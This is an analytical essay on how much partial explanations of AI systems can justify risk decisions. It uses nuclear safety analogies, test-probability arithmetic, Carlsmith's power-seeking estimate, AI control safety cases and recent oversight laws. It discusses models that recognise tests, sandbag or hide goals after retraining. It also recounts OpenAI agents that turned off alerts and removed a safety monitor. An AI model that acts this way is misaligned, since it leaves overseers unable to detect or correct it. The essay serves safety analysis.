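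Regulators now call the problem completeness uncertainty. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) separates known gaps from unknown ones. For a known gap, such as a hazard that nobody has modelled, engineers can extend the analysis or do a bounding analysis, which shows that even the worst credible outcome would add very little risk. They can't do that for an unknown gap, so they rely on safety margins and on monitoring the plant. The commission's staff also ask for more justification as the estimated risk approaches the limit. They review a result at about a tenth of the limit fairly lightly, but would probably audit the analysis behind one close to it.

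An AI company could treat its known gaps the same way. If it has never tested how a model behaves when it controls a bank account, it can assume the worst and check whether the loss would be tolerable, or forbid that use until it has done the tests.

### What a partial explanation adds

A partial explanation can direct tests to the places where failures are most likely. Suppose an AI agent passes 3,000 trials but has access to someone's passwords in only 30 of them. The upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1% for the full mix of cases but about 10% for cases with passwords. If researchers discover that its failures depend on having passwords, they can run 3,000 trials with passwords, and if the agent passes them all, that bound also falls to 0.1%. Without the explanation, they would have to guess which of many possible conditions to test.

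Researchers can also use a partial explanation to test for one dangerous property, such as a hidden goal. Suppose the developers of a new model start with a 10% probability that it has the property. Their test, perhaps based on the model's internal numbers, catches 80% of models that have it and gives a false alarm for 5% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the property. The test misses 20 of them and passes 855 of the other 900, so a model that passes has a 2.3% probability of having the property (20 in 875). If the test raises an alarm, the probability is 64% (80 in 125).

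Now suppose that models recognise the test and behave differently, so that detection falls to 30%. The test then misses 70 of the 100 dangerous models, so 70 of the 925 models with a clean result (7.6%) are dangerous. Developers who don't know that detection has fallen will underestimate the risk by a factor of three, because a clean result looks the same in both cases. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when researchers suppressed its recognition of being tested.

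Developers also need evidence for the 80% detection rate. They can measure it by training some models to have a hidden goal and counting how many the test catches. But a deliberately trained goal may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so the measured rate may be too high for models with accidental goals.

A second test helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. If it has the same error rates as the first test and its errors are independent, a second clean result lowers the probability from 2.3% to about 0.5%. If both tests miss exactly the same models, the probability stays at 2.3%.

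Nuclear engineers call the equivalent problem common-cause failure. For example, two pumps may both fail because the same mechanic maintained them badly. In the 1960s, a contractor estimated the yearly chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 1 in 10^8 and 1 in 10^16. At the lower rate, according to the NRC's history, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before such an accident. Officials realised that the contractor had no good way to estimate common-cause failures and did not use the figures.

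### The unexplained part is not a random sample

An investigator who has explained 90% of a system's behaviour and found nothing wrong has good evidence about the other 10% only if nothing has pushed the dangerous behaviour there. Customs officers who search 90% of the containers entering a port face a similar problem. Smugglers who can't tell which containers the officers will open will lose about 90% of their goods, but smugglers who know which 10% the officers never open will lose almost nothing.

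Training can teach an AI model to pass a test without removing the property the test is meant to detect, even if the model plans nothing. In the example above, the test flagged 125 of the 1,000 models, of which 80 really had the dangerous property. Suppose the developers retrain all 125 until they pass. If retraining removes the property from half of the 80 and only teaches the other half to pass the test, 40 of the 125 are still dangerous. A retrained model with a clean result therefore has a 32% probability of being dangerous. If the developers had discarded the flagged models and started again, the probability after a clean result would have stayed at 2.3%. Anyone reading a clean result needs to know how many times the developers tried to get it and what they changed between attempts.

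A capable AI might also avoid detection on purpose. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination spreads and is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking AI would work against anyone who tried to stop it. A fault tree for a reactor can treat a stuck valve as a result of chance and poor maintenance, but one for such an AI would have to include failures that the AI causes deliberately, when they help it.

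The unexplained part of a model's behaviour can also become more important when conditions change. Interpretability researchers have explained some of the tidy mechanisms in language models but few of the messy rules of thumb, many of which probably matter only on unusual inputs. If one of these rules affects 1 prompt in 100,000, 3,000 ordinary tests have only about a 3% chance of revealing its effect even once. A company could then sell the model to an industry where such prompts arrive every hour, and the tests would no longer be representative of its use, even though the model had not changed.

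### Multiplying abstract steps

Nobody can run trials of humanity losing control of AI, so people estimate that risk by argument. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people will be able to build AI that plans, understands how power works and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% |
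| They will have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| It will be much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build AI that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the AI in use will seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
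| That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate highly unstable and hoped mainly to make the argument easier to debate. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, and *AI Probability Trees*, a summary of his argument, notes that he no longer fully endorses the original figures. Some are also out of date. AI systems now prove famous conjectures and carry out long tasks as agents, so 65% by 2070 looks much too low for the first premise. Changing it to 100% and keeping the other figures the same would bring the overall estimate to about 8%.

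Carlsmith's argument is a partial explanation of a future event. He didn't specify a technology, a company or a plan, so he didn't have to work out what a superhuman strategist would do. Someone who rejects the conclusion can point to the premise they doubt.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky objects to this way of estimating. His main example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave each a 50% chance. By the time Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

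Yudkowsky thinks people make three mistakes when they multiply the probabilities of successive stages. They fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened. If Trump had already won four stages, he would plainly be a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed. They also overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. This third mistake matters more as the number of stages grows. Six stages with a 90% chance each give a combined probability of 53%, but someone who cautiously puts each at 70% gets only 12%.

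Multiplying the probabilities is correct, provided that each one is conditional on the earlier stages. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had broken down the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. That seems fair, since Silver's forecast is one example and was chosen after it had gone wrong.

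Carlsmith made his probabilities conditional too, so if he made the first mistake, it was in imagining the conditions poorly. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares praises the report but thinks 5% is much too low. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objects to the framing. Carlsmith treats catastrophe as the outcome that requires every step to hold, but one could equally treat safety that way. Someone who gives each of six steps a 70% chance will put the chance of disaster at 12% if disaster requires all six, and at 88% if safety does.

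*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing alternatives can create the opposite bias. A forecaster who keeps adding routes to an event, each with a modest probability, can make almost anything look likely. A long list of routes is therefore no more reliable than a long chain of steps. It helps to calculate the probability both ways and look for the assumption that explains the difference.

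Some sceptics instead ask separately whether an AI wants to take over and whether it could. They regard an AI that neither wants to nor could as a flawed tool, and one that could but doesn't want to as a powerful friend. In their view, an AI that wants to take over but can't will fail and give people a warning, and only an AI that both wants to and can is a disaster. They expect many failed attempts before any AI is strong enough to succeed, with each failure leading to better security, more research and stricter rules. An AI might prefer to wait until it was stronger, but then a rival AI with other goals could overtake it.

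A common reply is that if one AI fails to take over, people will build a more capable one. The disagreement is about whether defences improve faster than AI does. Suppose the first attempt has a 5% chance of success. If every failure halves the chance for the next attempt, the total risk never reaches 10%. If the chance stays at 5%, the total risk reaches 64% after 20 attempts. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was arguably a warning. OpenAI has since let in outside assessors, but it has also released a more capable model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, so it is not clear whether defences are improving faster than AI.

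### Safety cases

Engineers in several industries use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones until each rests on a test, a calculation or an assumption that a reader can examine.

*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for AI, about a hypothetical AI agent that works inside the company that built it. The main claim is that the agent will not smuggle out sensitive information. The paper aims to show that the company's controls, such as monitoring, would stop the agent if it tried, so the argument doesn't depend on the agent having good intentions.

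The evidence comes from a control evaluation. A red team, which plays the attacker, builds models that try to steal data in an imitation of the real workplace, to test whether the company's controls stop them. The case needs three further claims. The red team must have brought out the model's full ability to steal data. The controls must work at least as well in real use as they did in the evaluation. The developers must be cautious when they use the results to predict the chance of a theft.

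This design doesn't depend on knowing what a model wants, which is the hardest question about it. But each of the three claims can still be wrong because of something people don't understand. A model may deliberately perform badly when the red team tries to bring out its abilities, as some models have in tests by Apollo Research. The real workplace may contain a way out that the imitation lacks. And the red team can only build attackers that use methods a person or model has thought of, so a strongly uncontainable agent could use a method that none of them considered.

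The risk depends heavily on what the company does after an alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that the controls stop all 300 attempts in the evaluation. By the rule of three, each attempt could still have a 1% chance of success. At that rate, if the company blocks each attempt but lets the agent carry on, the chance of at least one theft in 100 attempts is about 63%. If it shuts the agent down after the first attempt it catches, the chance stays at 1%. Shutting the agent down works only if alerts reach someone, and in one of the October cases at OpenAI an agent had turned them off.

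A reader who disagrees with a safety case can challenge a specific part of it. Someone who thinks the red team was too weak, for example, can ask for a stronger one, which is more productive than arguing about whether AI is safe in general. But a tidy structure can make weak evidence look strong. According to Lewis and colleagues, the executive summary of the 1975 reactor study had this effect. They thought it gave too little emphasis to the uncertainties and had lent itself to misuse.

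### What companies and legislators rely on

Suzuki and Wang conclude from their theorem that people should design AI governance on the premise that explanations will always be incomplete. Recent arrangements are consistent with that advice. They mostly give outsiders access or require companies to report what they do, and they don't require anyone to explain a model completely.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR would have access much like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can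 redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Assessors inside a company can learn what a clean test result doesn't show, such as how often the developers retrained a model before it passed. They may also learn of tests left out of published reports. But the agreed scope of an assessment can exclude the most important question, as it did when OpenAI gave METR's investigators seven questions and none covered the role of training. And the companies invited these assessors, so presumably they could stop doing so.

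State laws are harder to withdraw from. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks setting out how they will assess and limit serious risks. It also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits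 don't start until 2028.

Much like monitoring for reactors, incident reports are the main way to learn about AI dangers that nobody had anticipated. If the deadline is short, the first report will usually arrive before anyone can explain the incident. This is sensible, because other companies may need the warning more than the explanation. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face.

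An audit can establish whether a company follows its framework, but it is much harder to tell whether the framework would catch a danger its authors didn't foresee. The nuclear commission's staff can compare an estimated accident rate with a numerical limit, and look harder when the two are close. AI auditors have no comparable estimate, because nobody has the kind of failure rates for the parts of a language model that engineers have for pumps and valves.

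### When a partial explanation is enough

How much explanation a decision needs depends on what happens if the decision is wrong. Suppose releasing a model would bring a benefit worth 1 unit, but would cause a loss of 20 units if the model has the dangerous property in the earlier example. Release is worthwhile if the probability of the property is below 5%. A clean result from the test that catches 80% of cases leaves a probability of 2.3%, so the company should release the model. If the model recognises the test, the same result leaves 7.6%, so the company shouldn't release it. If the possible loss is 1,000 units, the probability has to be below 0.1%, and both figures are far too high.

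A partial explanation is usually enough when people would notice a failure quickly and could undo it. A shop can let an AI approve refunds of up to $50 without knowing how the AI decides, as long as someone checks the totals every day and can switch it off. The first few bad refunds would cost little and improve the shop's estimate of the failure rate. Tests used to estimate the risk should resemble the real work, and the decision to use the AI should still make sense if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

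A partial explanation can also be enough when much more is at stake, if every serious accident would have to pass through one step that people understand and control. Rasmussen's team could know that a large release of radioactivity required melted fuel without having a complete list of accidents. Similarly, a laboratory that lets an AI design molecules could rely on the fact that no molecule can harm anyone until somebody makes it. People would have to control that step themselves, because the protection disappears if the AI can order the molecules from a supplier or persuade a technician to make them without a safety check.

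If one failure would be irreversible, a clean test record is not enough when the system could have recognised the tests or the developers trained it until it passed. More tests of the same kind won't help much, because they can all miss the same problem. A record from earlier, weaker systems or from narrower uses is also not enough for a decision that creates new conditions, such as letting AI systems run a company's research with nobody approving their choices. If people can't find a step they can control, they can start with a smaller, reversible version of the decision.

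Finally, an explanation may cover nearly everything except the part the decision depends on. OpenAI can describe almost every step its agents took to remove a safety monitor in October, but not why they removed it. Its account is enough to justify putting the monitor back and keeping agents away from it. Before letting agents maintain their own monitoring, OpenAI would need to know whether they tend to evade it.
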